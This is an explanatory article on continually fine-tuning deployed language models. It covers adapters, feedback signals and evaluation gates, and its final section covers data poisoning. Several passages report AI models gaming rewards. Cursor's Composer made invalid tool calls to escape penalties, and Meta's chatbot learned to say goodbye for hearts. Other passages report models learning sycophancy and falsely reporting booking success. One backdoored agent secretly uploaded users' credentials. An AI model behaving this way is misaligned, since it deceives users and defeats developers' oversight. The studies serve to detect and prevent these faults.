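# Continual Fine-Tuning of Deployed Language Models: Evaluation Gates, Data Poisoning and Rollback

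## How a deployed language model is updated

Continual fine-tuning is the repeated further training of a language model that people are already using. The developer collects feedback from the model's conversations, such as ratings, corrections and complaints, trains a new version on it, and replaces the old version. For example, a support assistant whose training stopped in January will keep describing the old returns policy after it changes in March, and users will repeatedly point out the error. Fine-tuning on their feedback is one way to fix it. However, this also gives whoever supplies the feedback some influence over how the next version behaves, and it can damage abilities the developer didn't intend to change.

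Each new version of the model is an update. The incumbent is the version now serving users, and the candidate is the version the developer has just trained to replace it.

### What training does to the weights

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for running text through them. The procedure takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The model generates text by picking a token, appending it and repeating the calculation. This doesn't change the weights, but training does. A training program compares the model's output with a target, works out whether a small increase in each weight would move the output closer to the target or further away, and shifts all the weights slightly in the better direction. The main kinds of fine-tuning differ in what they use as the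 target.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with good answers. Training raises the probability of each answer by maximising the sum, over its tokens, of log P(next token | prompt and the answer so far). If the model gives the right next token a probability of 0.2, the penalty is −ln 0.2, or 1.61; at 0.5 it is 0.69. Supervised fine-tuning suits cases where someone can write down what the model should have said.

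Preference training needs only a judgement that one answer is better than another. One method trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r by minimising the penalty −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 higher. This step produces a reward model for the chat model but does not change the chat model itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model without a reward model, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

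In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and learns from scores given by a reward model, a rule, or the measured reactions of users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chat characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger with supervised fine-tuning, then a small amount of DPO to fix urgent safety and style faults, then reinforcement learning. The team preferred GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely. A penalty grows as the model moves away from an average of its earlier saved states, which keeps each update small.

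Reinforcement learning is also where a flawed target does the most harm, because the model can find answers that score well but that people don't like. This happened with Meta's version 12. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, its win rate was only 43.7%. Engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the live test. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had overfitted to the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

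### Adapters

Fine-tuning can change every weight, but then each update is a full-sized copy of the model. The usual economy is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix W and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is small. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so the adapter adds 131,072, or 0.78% of the matrix. Training begins with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before. In practice, a constant, α/r, scales the correction. *BaLoRA* (2026), a recent variant, uses the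 same frozen matrix and the same zero initialization.

After training, the developer can add BA to W, so that the model runs no slower, and later subtract it to recover W. The developer can also keep the two separate and swap adapters while the base model stays in memory. Adapters are small enough that a developer who updates often can keep every past version. Hu and colleagues cut a saved version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by training rank-4 adapters on two kinds of matrix. A hundred adapted versions then took about 354 gigabytes including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

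A small adapter can still cause a large change in behaviour, because its correction applies to every input that passes through the matrix, including inputs unrelated to the examples in the batch.

### One turn of the cycle

A hypothetical company runs a customer-support assistant that handles 1,000,000 conversations a week. Customers rate 50,000 of them, and the company keeps 20,000 of those to train a new adapter each week. The assistant therefore learns from 2% of its conversations, filtered first by which ones customers rate and then by which ones the company keeps. This filtering affects security as well as quality, because an attacker who plants 200 conversations that pass both filters supplies only 0.02% of the week's traffic but 1% of the training data.

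The week's work runs in this order:

1. The service logs conversations together with their feedback signals, meaning anything users do that can become training data or reward. It passes on the 50,000 rated conversations.
2. The developer removes private data, duplicates and junk, and looks for poisoned examples, which someone has planted to teach the model something its developer does not want. What remains is the batch of 20,000.
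3. A training run turns the batch into a candidate, here one adapter. Developers often mix in examples from earlier training, a practice called replay, so that the model does not forget old behaviour.
4. The candidate answers a held-out set, test examples that never enter training. So do the incumbent and a reference model, an older and thoroughly tested version that stays fixed. An evaluation gate compares the results with pass marks set in advance and yields a list of regressions, the things the incumbent did correctly and the candidate does worse.
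5. If the candidate passes, testers look for backdoors (bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger) and attack the model as a hostile user would. Their findings go to whoever decides on release.
6. A staged release gives the candidate to a small share of users and widens the share if nothing goes wrong. This step produces the first measurements from real use.
7. Monitoring continues after full release. If trouble appears, a rollback returns users to an earlier version. Otherwise the candidate is the new incumbent, and its conversations are the raw material for next week.

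Throughout the seven steps, the developer keeps a record, called the lineage, of the data, weights, code, tests and approvals behind each version. Without it, a fault found at step 7 is hard to trace to a batch.

The closest published system to this example is Airbnb's. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 40 human support agents choose between two suggested replies while serving customers, record whether they used one and why, and flag knowledge that the system lacked. The agents annotated more than 5,000 cases, and a language model acting as judge then filtered the annotations. It removed 34.5% of the examples meant for the model that writes replies, and the team trained on the rest with LoRA-type adapters. Updates that had taken three months under the old offline process now took weeks, and the paper gives the update frequency as weekly. The agents adopted the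 suggested replies 4.5% more often than before. However, these agents were paid staff who knew the right answer, and customer ratings are less reliable and easier to manipulate.

Meta's cycle was slower and had more checks at the end. A model went live only after automated safety evaluations and a red-team review, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Meta then ran a seven-day A/B test, with about 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the old. Seven of the eight versions Meta released after launch improved on their baseline.

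The two companies also differ over where training starts. Nie and colleagues began the supervised stage from the same public Llama 3.1 checkpoint each time, while Zhao and colleagues recommend continuing from the previous checkpoint with a mix of old and new data. Starting afresh takes more computing, but a bad batch won't affect the next version if the developer removes it from the data first. When each version builds on the last, the batch can affect every later version even after the developer removes it.

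Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, point out that after an update a model can give a different output for the same input, and that users may have no way to understand why.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

A developer can change an assistant's behavior without training by changing the text the model receives, which leaves its weights unchanged. The system prompt, which precedes each conversation, can include an instruction to stop offering refunds. Retrieval fetches documents and adds them to the user's question, so correcting a policy page corrects the answers based on it. User memory stores notes about a person and supplies them in later sessions. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback.

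These update methods differ in how easily a developer can undo a mistake. A developer can delete a harmful document or note, but nobody can reliably find and remove a single harmful learned behavior from a model's weights. A developer can also remove an adapter, but this discards everything the model learned from that batch of training data, including what was useful.

Real products mix these methods. Airbnb retrains the models that find and rank documents as well as the one that writes the reply. Engram, a startup founded in 2025, trains models on a customer's information. In research described in AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, it combines that training with structured notes and document search. Testing the weights alone therefore covers only part of the system users interact with. The company in the example would have to test its candidate with the prompt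 and documents it will run with, and test again when those change substantially.

### Periodic updates and learning that never pauses

The weekly adapter is a file of fixed numbers, so if the company tests it on Monday and releases it on Thursday, customers get the same adapter that was tested. Some researchers and startups want to remove that interval and let the weights change as conversations come in. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, uses "continual learning" for a model that updates itself from data it receives during use, whereas AI Engineer notes that continual learning can also happen in periodic batches.

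In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in January 2026, Fazl Barez argues that a safety report is useful because users get the same model the evaluator tested. Once the weights change during use, they get a different one. Later learning can erode the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because both change the same weights. Barez imagines a coding assistant that learns from satisfied users. People who object to a refusal often turn out to have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually learns to give way, and after six months the original refusal test no longer describes it, even though nobody has attacked it. Continuous testing creates another problem, because the model also learns from the tests and may learn to pass them. *How might continual learning affect safety and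 alignment?* adds that safety training now has the advantage of coming last, which it loses if the model keeps learning after deployment.

Barez proposes four remedies and describes none of them as fully developed. They translate unevenly to a weekly cycle:

- Drift bounds would keep a model within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and trigger a new evaluation beyond it. The difficulty is the choice of distance, because a small movement in the weights can change an important behaviour.
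- Update logs would record what the model learned from use. A company that trains in batches can simply keep each batch.
- Compartmentalisation would separate stable parts, which carry the safety behaviour, from parts that learn. An adapter on a frozen base looks like this but falls short of it: the model's output depends on the sum W + BA, and BA can override a refusal that W alone would have produced.
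- Continuous certification would replace one-time approval with constant monitoring that regulators can see.

The main reply, which Barez grants at the outset, is that when updates come as separate versions, each evaluation holds until the next version, when the evaluator tests again. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a later paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, including Barez, excludes new version releases for much the same reason. The paper describes testing after every step of learning as ideal but infeasible for systems that change often and separately for each user. The number of candidates to test supports this view, since updating one shared adapter weekly produces 52 a year, while updating separate weights for each of 100,000 customers would produce 100,000 every week. For such systems, the paper suggests limits on how much experience a model may accumulate,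 and circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when monitors can no longer predict it.

The reply is sound only if the developer repeats the tests and finishes them before the next update is due. It also doesn't solve the problem of an assistant that learns to give way. A weekly batch of ratings carries the same bias as a continuous stream. If the refusal rate falls by 0.3 percentage points a week, each drop is too small to fail a comparison with the incumbent model, but the total reaches 6 points after twenty weeks. Comparison with a fixed reference model can catch this decline, and keeping separate versions makes that comparison possible, but someone still has to run it.

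The developers who have published short update intervals all test each new version between training and release. Meta deployed eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month, and Airbnb describes a weekly cycle. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has the shortest of these intervals. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a new version as often as every five hours, each checked against test suites before release. That pace can produce up to 33 candidates a week, which allows plenty of time for automated tests but very little for human testing. Learning without any pause remains an ambition for general-purpose products. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's founders imagine a model for every person that is always training, but Barez wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached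 frontier models. It is harder to establish how often the largest developers change the weights behind their chatbots because, as Barez also observed, they disclose little about it.

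## Choosing the feedback to train on

Users rarely tell an assistant whether its answer was correct. They click thumbs up or down, rephrase the question, keep or delete what it wrote, or leave. A developer who trains on one of these signals is using it as a proxy for answer quality, and the model also learns any other behavior that earns the same signal. This happens even when no one is trying to manipulate the feedback.

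The support company in the example could collect any of these:

| Signal | In the support example | What it measures | What it can reward by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rating | A thumbs-up after a reply | Whether the customer was pleased at that moment | Flattery, goodbyes, false assurances |
| Side-by-side preference | Someone picks the better of two replies | Which reply that person likes more | Agreeing with a mistaken customer |
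| Edit that persists | The customer sends a drafted complaint letter unchanged | Whether the work was good enough to keep | Avoiding difficult work |
| Dissatisfied follow-up | "No, I asked about the other order" | Whether the customer noticed a fault | One person's taste, or giving in |
| Expert correction | A support agent rewrites the reply | What a trained person thinks is right | Quirks of the experts' guidelines |
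| Model as judge | Another model grades the reply | How well the reply fits written criteria | Plausible errors, favoured wording |

### Ratings and reactions

Ratings come from the people the assistant serves and cost nothing to collect, but few users give them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on Love reactions, the hearts that Meta AI users can add to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The team chose hearts because they correlated with users returning. When the share of hearted replies on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These correlations don't establish that a model that earns more hearts will keep more users.

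The team trained a reward model on a million replies to predict the chance of a heart. It then trained three versions of the chat model with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. In a live test, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts than the version without the heart reward, and the 0.3 version received 28% more. With a base rate of 0.1%, a 28% rise is 280 extra hearts per million replies. The helpfulness score fell by about 4% at a weight of 0.1 and 16% at 0.3.

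The model had also learned to say goodbye more often. Users tend to give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average reply to have received one. The share of replies with "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and then 2.8%, and the 0.3 version sometimes said it turn after turn to a user who hadn't finished. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way the developer did not intend. The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, and filtering its training data barely helped. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

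Meta's character team found similar faults in thumbs-up data. Users often left the early clarifying question unrated and gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed, so a model trained to predict their ratings favoured long answers over questions. Nie and colleagues compare the bias towards closing pleasantries to the sycophancy, or undue flattery and agreement, for which OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025. They also found that the ratio of positive to negative ratings differed between kinds of conversation, so the reward model could score the kind of conversation instead of the quality of the reply. The team uses these signals only to help rank several candidate answers, keeping the best for supervised training, and not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

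Another difficulty in support work is that customers often can't see whether the assistant did what it said. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested this with two small models on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent changes bookings and orders for a simulated customer who never sees the database. Each night the models trained on conversations in which a separate model judged the customer to be satisfied. Those judgments were correct, since the customers were thanking the agent, but 80% of the selected conversations were failures. Over 30 days the larger model fell from completing 23% of the test tasks to 4%. Misplaced thanks explain only part of that loss, because a version trained only on true successes also fell, to 13%. The difference was clearest on airline tasks, where the version trained on true successes ended at 35% and the one trained on satisfied customers'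 conversations ended at 2%.

The 80% figure depends on how often the assistant fails. Suppose customers approve 90% of solved conversations and 60% of unsolved ones. If the support company's assistant solves 85% of its cases, failures make up 10.5% of approved conversations (0.09/0.855), or about 2,100 examples in a batch of 20,000. If it solved only 20%, failures would make up 73%. Training on approved conversations therefore does less damage to a good assistant, but the 2,100 failures would probably be concentrated in the tasks it does worst.

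Polite wording can mislead the model that reads customer feedback, even when the customer knows the outcome. In Kongsilp's simulated shop, an early version of this model scored "thank you so much for trying to help me!" as full approval of a failed purchase. Three of five runs collapsed after learning from one to three such examples on the first night. These runs learned from at most six examples that night, so three bad ones would do far less harm in a batch of 20,000. A later version first checked whether the message was a clear verdict on the result. It misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8%, but it also recognised only 59% of real acceptances, down from 70%. A company that has 50,000 rated conversations and needs 20,000 has enough to discard the unclear ones.

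### Side-by-side preferences

Asking raters to choose between two answers avoids differences in how generously they score, but it is often blamed for sycophancy, on the theory that people choose the answer that agrees with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this theory on three public datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, grading each answer on a scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers play the user; 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where website visitors vote; and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries. In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie in agreeableness.

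So the general preference for agreement is weak, and it is partly justified because users are often right. But the datasets differ in the case that matters most, when the user makes an invalid claim about morals or relationships. There, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the labels and did not train a model on them, but the difference is a reason to check who the raters are and what they are told to do.

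Individual choices are noisy. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair and compared reward models with and without training on the results. When the models were tested against one randomly chosen annotator, accuracy stayed between 59% and 60% with or without this training. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 67% to 71%. Training on single, unchecked labels worked about as well as training on unanimous ones, so a developer with money for extra reviews should spend it on the test set first. However, the experiment concerned how engaging a reply was, and questions of fact may need stricter labels.

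Preferences also go out of date. Meta's reward model from September 2024 agreed with annotators on 61% of interactive chats from its own period but only 50% to 51% of chats from three later batches, which is no better than chance. Retraining on each new batch restored the accuracy.

### Follow-up messages and expert corrections

When an answer is wrong, many users say so in their next message, and often say what was wrong. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled 109 real conversations turn by turn and found that more than half of the user messages after the first contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of its detections were right.

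Praise was rarer than complaints and less trustworthy. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read them, they found users congratulating the model for not refusing, or encouraging it in a jailbreak (an attempt to talk it out of its safety training). A developer who trains on all praise will include some of these exchanges. Complaints seemed safer in this respect, because refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere.

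Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers using the complaints, and trained on the rewrites. This helped on short test questions but not on long, complex ones, so they called the signal noisy. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute that reading. They planted errors in good answers, for example by reversing a condition in a piece of code, and asked models to improve the answers with and without a simulated user's correction. A large model fixed 95.6% of the errors with the correction and 86.3% without it, while a small model fixed 77.9% with it and 42.7% without. On real conversations the gains were 19 and 27 points. These results show that the corrections contain information the models lack, but not whether training on thousands of them improves a model, which is what Liu and colleagues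 measured.

Some recent methods skip the classification step. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains directly on users' follow-up messages. Its training signal is close to zero when the next message is unrelated to the answer, as when a user asks for an email and then asks an arithmetic question. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports gains from learning on follow-ups and users' conversation histories, but it uses a fixed dataset and leaves continual learning from a model's own users to future work.

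Expert corrections are the cleanest and most expensive feedback. Meta's annotators rewrote replies that broke a character's instructions, and violations fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, although much else changed between those versions. Airbnb could get corrections cheaply because its support agents were already answering customers. Han and colleagues argue that experts have a drawback: they follow a guideline, and ordinary users may want something else. A fault in the guideline also affects every label. After emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12, Meta had to change its annotation guidelines as well as its data.

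### A model as judge

A model can grade every conversation, including the 95% that the support company's customers never rate, but its errors are correlated with those of the model it grades. This matters most for corrections. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared answers written with and without the user's feedback, taking the cases in which only the answer written with feedback fixed the fault. They then asked a strong model which answer was better. For the large model's answers, it chose correctly in 54.6% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those from real conversations. The planted-error figure is more reliable, because the automatic check of whether a fault was fixed agreed well with human annotators on planted errors but poorly on real conversations.

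Liu and colleagues found further evidence of this. A reward model scored an answer written in response to a user's complaint above a fresh answer only 19% of the time when its input left out the complaint, and 48% of the time when the complaint was included. A judge's input should therefore include the follow-up message and, for support questions, the returns policy and the order record.

A grading rubric can also reward agreement unintentionally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favoured avoiding corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. They trained a small Llama model against rubrics for 20 such values, and against rubrics for the opposite values. Undue agreement averaged 39.9% with the original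 values and 36.9% with their opposites. The difference is small, and the team had picked values likely to produce it; with 20 random values, it went in both directions. But it appeared for all 20 selected values and grew throughout training, so it is worth spending a few minutes reading a rubric before using it.

Letting a model judge its own work is riskier still. In Kongsilp's shop, models trained on their own judgments rose from 13 points to 55 in a week, then fell to 27 a week later, while models trained on the true outcome reached 62 and stayed there. These models were very small, and larger ones may judge their own work better.

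### Cursor's five-hour loop

Coding models are usually trained on simulated programming tasks. Cursor instead trains its model, Composer, on real sessions because, according to Jackson and colleagues, the person directing the computer is harder to simulate than the computer itself. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version from its editor, converts users' responses into rewards, and calculates changes to all the weights. It then tests the new version before release.

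The five-hour cycle helps keep the feedback current. Feedback on an older version may describe behaviour the current one no longer has, and training on it can more easily push a behaviour past the point where it helps. In a similar comparison at Meta, Nie and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest model's traffic gave 10.6% more engagement depth than using prompts from earlier versions.

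In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The two quality measures closely resemble the user responses that Cursor trains on, so they are better evidence that the optimisation worked than that the code improved. An edit can persist even if it contains a bug, as long as nobody has found it.

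Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. The first arose because Cursor was discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since discarded examples could not count against it. Cursor now keeps these examples and scores them as failures. The second arose from the reward for edits, which could not penalise the model for code it didn't write. The model began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some of those questions were useful, and no single conversation would have looked wrong. Cursor noticed the problem because it was monitoring the overall rate of editing, which was falling steeply. It changed the reward to stabilise that rate.

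Both faults arose because the scoring didn't penalize one kind of outcome. The support company would create the same problem if it excluded every conversation that the assistant handed to a human, because the assistant could then hand over difficult customers without penalty. The company should score handovers and plot how often they happen.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, because people with work to finish complain. This is true of faults that users can see, but complaints give little protection against the failures that users thanked the model for in Kongsilp's experiment.

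### OpenAI's goblins

An unintended reward can also affect conversations it was never meant for, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for "goblin" to be included in the check. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't look alarming, so OpenAI took no action.

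The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the analysis found them concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, whose prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as everything else.

To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. It favoured playful metaphors, including those about goblins and gremlins, although nobody had asked for these creatures specifically.

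The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins and gremlins without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred. The habit then lasted because some of the text the model produced during reinforcement learning was reused as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many references to goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

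OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had the Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the mentions.

Goblins are harmless and easy to search for, but a slight tendency to reassure or agree could spread by the same route, and no keyword would find it. Meta's routine offers partial protection. Nie and colleagues count stylistic features such as length, emoji and stock phrases in the preferred and rejected answers, and again in the model's output after each stage of training, to catch early any feature the reward favours. They also found that correcting the reward may not be enough. After they hid all emoji from the reward model, the chat model's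 average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emoji per reply in 120 training steps, because it was copying the style of old outputs in the earlier turns of its training conversations, even though those turns were only context for new answers.

### Users who reward harmful answers

Most of these faults appear across all users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) showed that a model can also learn to behave badly with only a few users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, repeating the cycle of conversation and training as a deployed system would. In one setting, the model was a travel assistant whose booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Admitting the error earned bad ratings, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out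 of the trip.

In another setting, users described temptations such as drug use, and some of them gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were "gameable" in this way, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice. For the support company, 2% would be 20,000 conversations a week, but a random check of 500 conversations would include only about ten of them.

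The obvious remedies did not work reliably. Mixing safety data into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using other models to filter out problematic conversations helped more, but sometimes left subtler manipulation behind. A follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), adapts three of these environments and finds that safety training can increase or reduce the harm, depending on the environment's design.

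The main doubt is whether real users resemble the simulated ones, whose backgrounds the researchers wrote to suggest gullibility. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found a related pattern with simulated audiences: training that raised sales by 6.3% came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, even though the model was told to stay truthful. In the live evidence from Meta, the effects were milder, mostly cheerfulness and premature goodbyes. But a developer who looked only at averages would miss a problem confined to 2% of users, so developers should break down their results by type of user, including those who seem confused or distressed.

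### Deciding what enters the batch

**Eligibility.** A rating should count only if the customer could tell whether the answer was right. For other answers, the company can use its own records, such as whether a refund went through. It should also separate corrections that apply to everyone from personal preferences. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model should not learn to make every pasta recipe vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real feedback this way, and it judged 47.9% to be relevant to all users. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of its decisions.

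Conversations in which the assistant had a profile of the user need extra care. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a matching profile placed just before the question raised undue agreement by 7 percentage points. If the developer removes the profile and trains on the reply, the model may learn to agree unduly by default.

**Consent and privacy.** Support conversations contain names, addresses and order numbers. Meta uses rules and models to remove identifying information before the data reaches annotators or training programs. Nie and colleagues describe that filter but not how users agree to the training. For the public WildChat dataset, which Liu and colleagues used, people explicitly agreed to share their logs in return for free access to GPT models. The support company should ask customers before it trains on their conversations, and link each example to the customer's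 answer. If a customer later withdraws, the company can then leave their examples out of every later batch, although an adapter already trained on those examples will still reflect them.

**Balance.** Customers who rate answers are not a representative sample of all users. Meta limits each character to 3% of its data, makes at least 10% of samples the opening turn of a conversation, removes near-duplicates, and samples by language, region, purpose and length to match real traffic or a chosen target. It previously picked "difficult" prompts by their low reward scores, but long conversations score low regardless of difficulty, and this method quadrupled the share of role-play and romance. It now picks prompts whose candidate answers differ most in score.

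Correct examples can be unbalanced too. When Kongsilp's larger model was trained only on true successes, about three quarters of them were airline tasks, where it was already strongest. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on telecom tasks, which were absent from the training examples, fell from 32% to 10%. With three runs and small tests, this is suggestive at best, but a simple example shows how such an imbalance can arise. Suppose refunds are 15% of the support company's traffic but only 5% of its ratings. Sampling the ratings at random puts 1,000 refund conversations in the batch. Matching the traffic would take 3,000, but customers rated only 2,500 refund conversations. The company has to get the other 500 from its support staff or accept a smaller share of refunds in the batch.

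Han and colleagues tried several weights for predicted hearts and judged 0.1 a reasonable compromise. For future work, they suggest a stricter rule, under which predicted hearts count only for answers that already score well on helpfulness. This prevents predicted hearts from making up for a wrong answer, as they can in a weighted sum. The stricter rule suits support work better, because answers can first be checked against the policy and the order record, with customer approval deciding only between those that pass.

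The company needs at least one outcome that it never uses as a reward or a filter for training data, because a model trained against a score can raise it without improving what the score is meant to measure. Over ten past versions of Meta's chat model, none of them trained directly on hearts, the heart predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Version 12 was trained against that score and raised it without improving what it was meant to measure. A good candidate for the company's outcome is whether the customer comes back about the same problem within seven days, because this is easy to record and politeness hardly affects it.

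Staff should also check a random sample of all conversations, rated or not. If the true success rate is 85%, checking 500 a week gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and checking 2,000 gives about 1.6. When the checkers find a fault, the company should collect other examples of it for the next training batch, but leave the checked conversations out of it.

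## How poisoned examples get in and take effect

The faults described so far arose without an attacker, but an attacker can use the same channels to change the model deliberately by planting examples or ratings. How much they can change depends on what they control, which ranges from a thumbs-up button to the model's weights.

### Who can insert data

| Source | What they control | What they usually can't control |
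|---|---|---|
| A customer | Their own messages and ratings | The assistant's replies, and which conversations the company keeps |
| A contractor or support agent | Answers, corrections and labels they write | The rest of the batch |
| A dataset supplier | Every prompt and answer in the set | The data that the buyer adds |
| An adapter or model supplier | Training data, training method and weights | The buyer's prompts and monitoring |
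| An insider | Potentially all of these, plus filters and records | Changes that need a colleague's approval |
| Another model | Answers, rewrites or grades it produces | Which of its outputs the developer uses |

A single customer controls very little, but anyone can become a customer, and one person can open many accounts. When a company trains on ratings, customers influence which replies the assistant is more likely to give, but they don't write them. They gain more control if the company also trains on their words. For example, Liu and colleagues had a model rewrite answers to address users' complaints, so a false complaint could produce a false training answer.

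If the model learns during the conversation, the attacker doesn't need to leave a rating. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) found that ordinary chat messages made attacks succeed more often when the model updated its weights on them than in matching sessions without updates. Most of the increase disappeared when the model updated instead on unrelated text or on harmless text about the same topic.

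A contractor who writes fine-tuning examples can directly write the answer an attacker wants the model to give. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whose workforce an attacker could join. They add that researchers have studied this route less than the poisoning of web pages.

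Suppliers can have even more control. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, list four kinds of access: adding training data, editing weights, publishing an adapter for others to download, and uploading data to a company's fine-tuning service. Someone who publishes a poisoned adapter doesn't need access to the victim's training run. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that outsiders have to keep their share of the data small to avoid alerting the developer, typically 5% or less in earlier studies, while a malicious model builder can poison all of it.

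In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) name nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations as the main threats to the most advanced models. They also describe a 2025 attack in which one security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safety training. The researcher had no access to DeepSeek's systems.

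### What the attacker wants

One aim is to plant a backdoor, such as making the assistant in the support example approve any refund when a message contains a particular phrase. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, built a more damaging backdoor into a model that runs commands on a computer. Once the date in its system prompt reached 2026, the model carried out the user's request and also uploaded the user's credentials, on at least 99.6% of requests. None of its replies mentioned the upload when it always picked the most likely next token, and fewer than 0.4% did when it chose tokens with some randomness.

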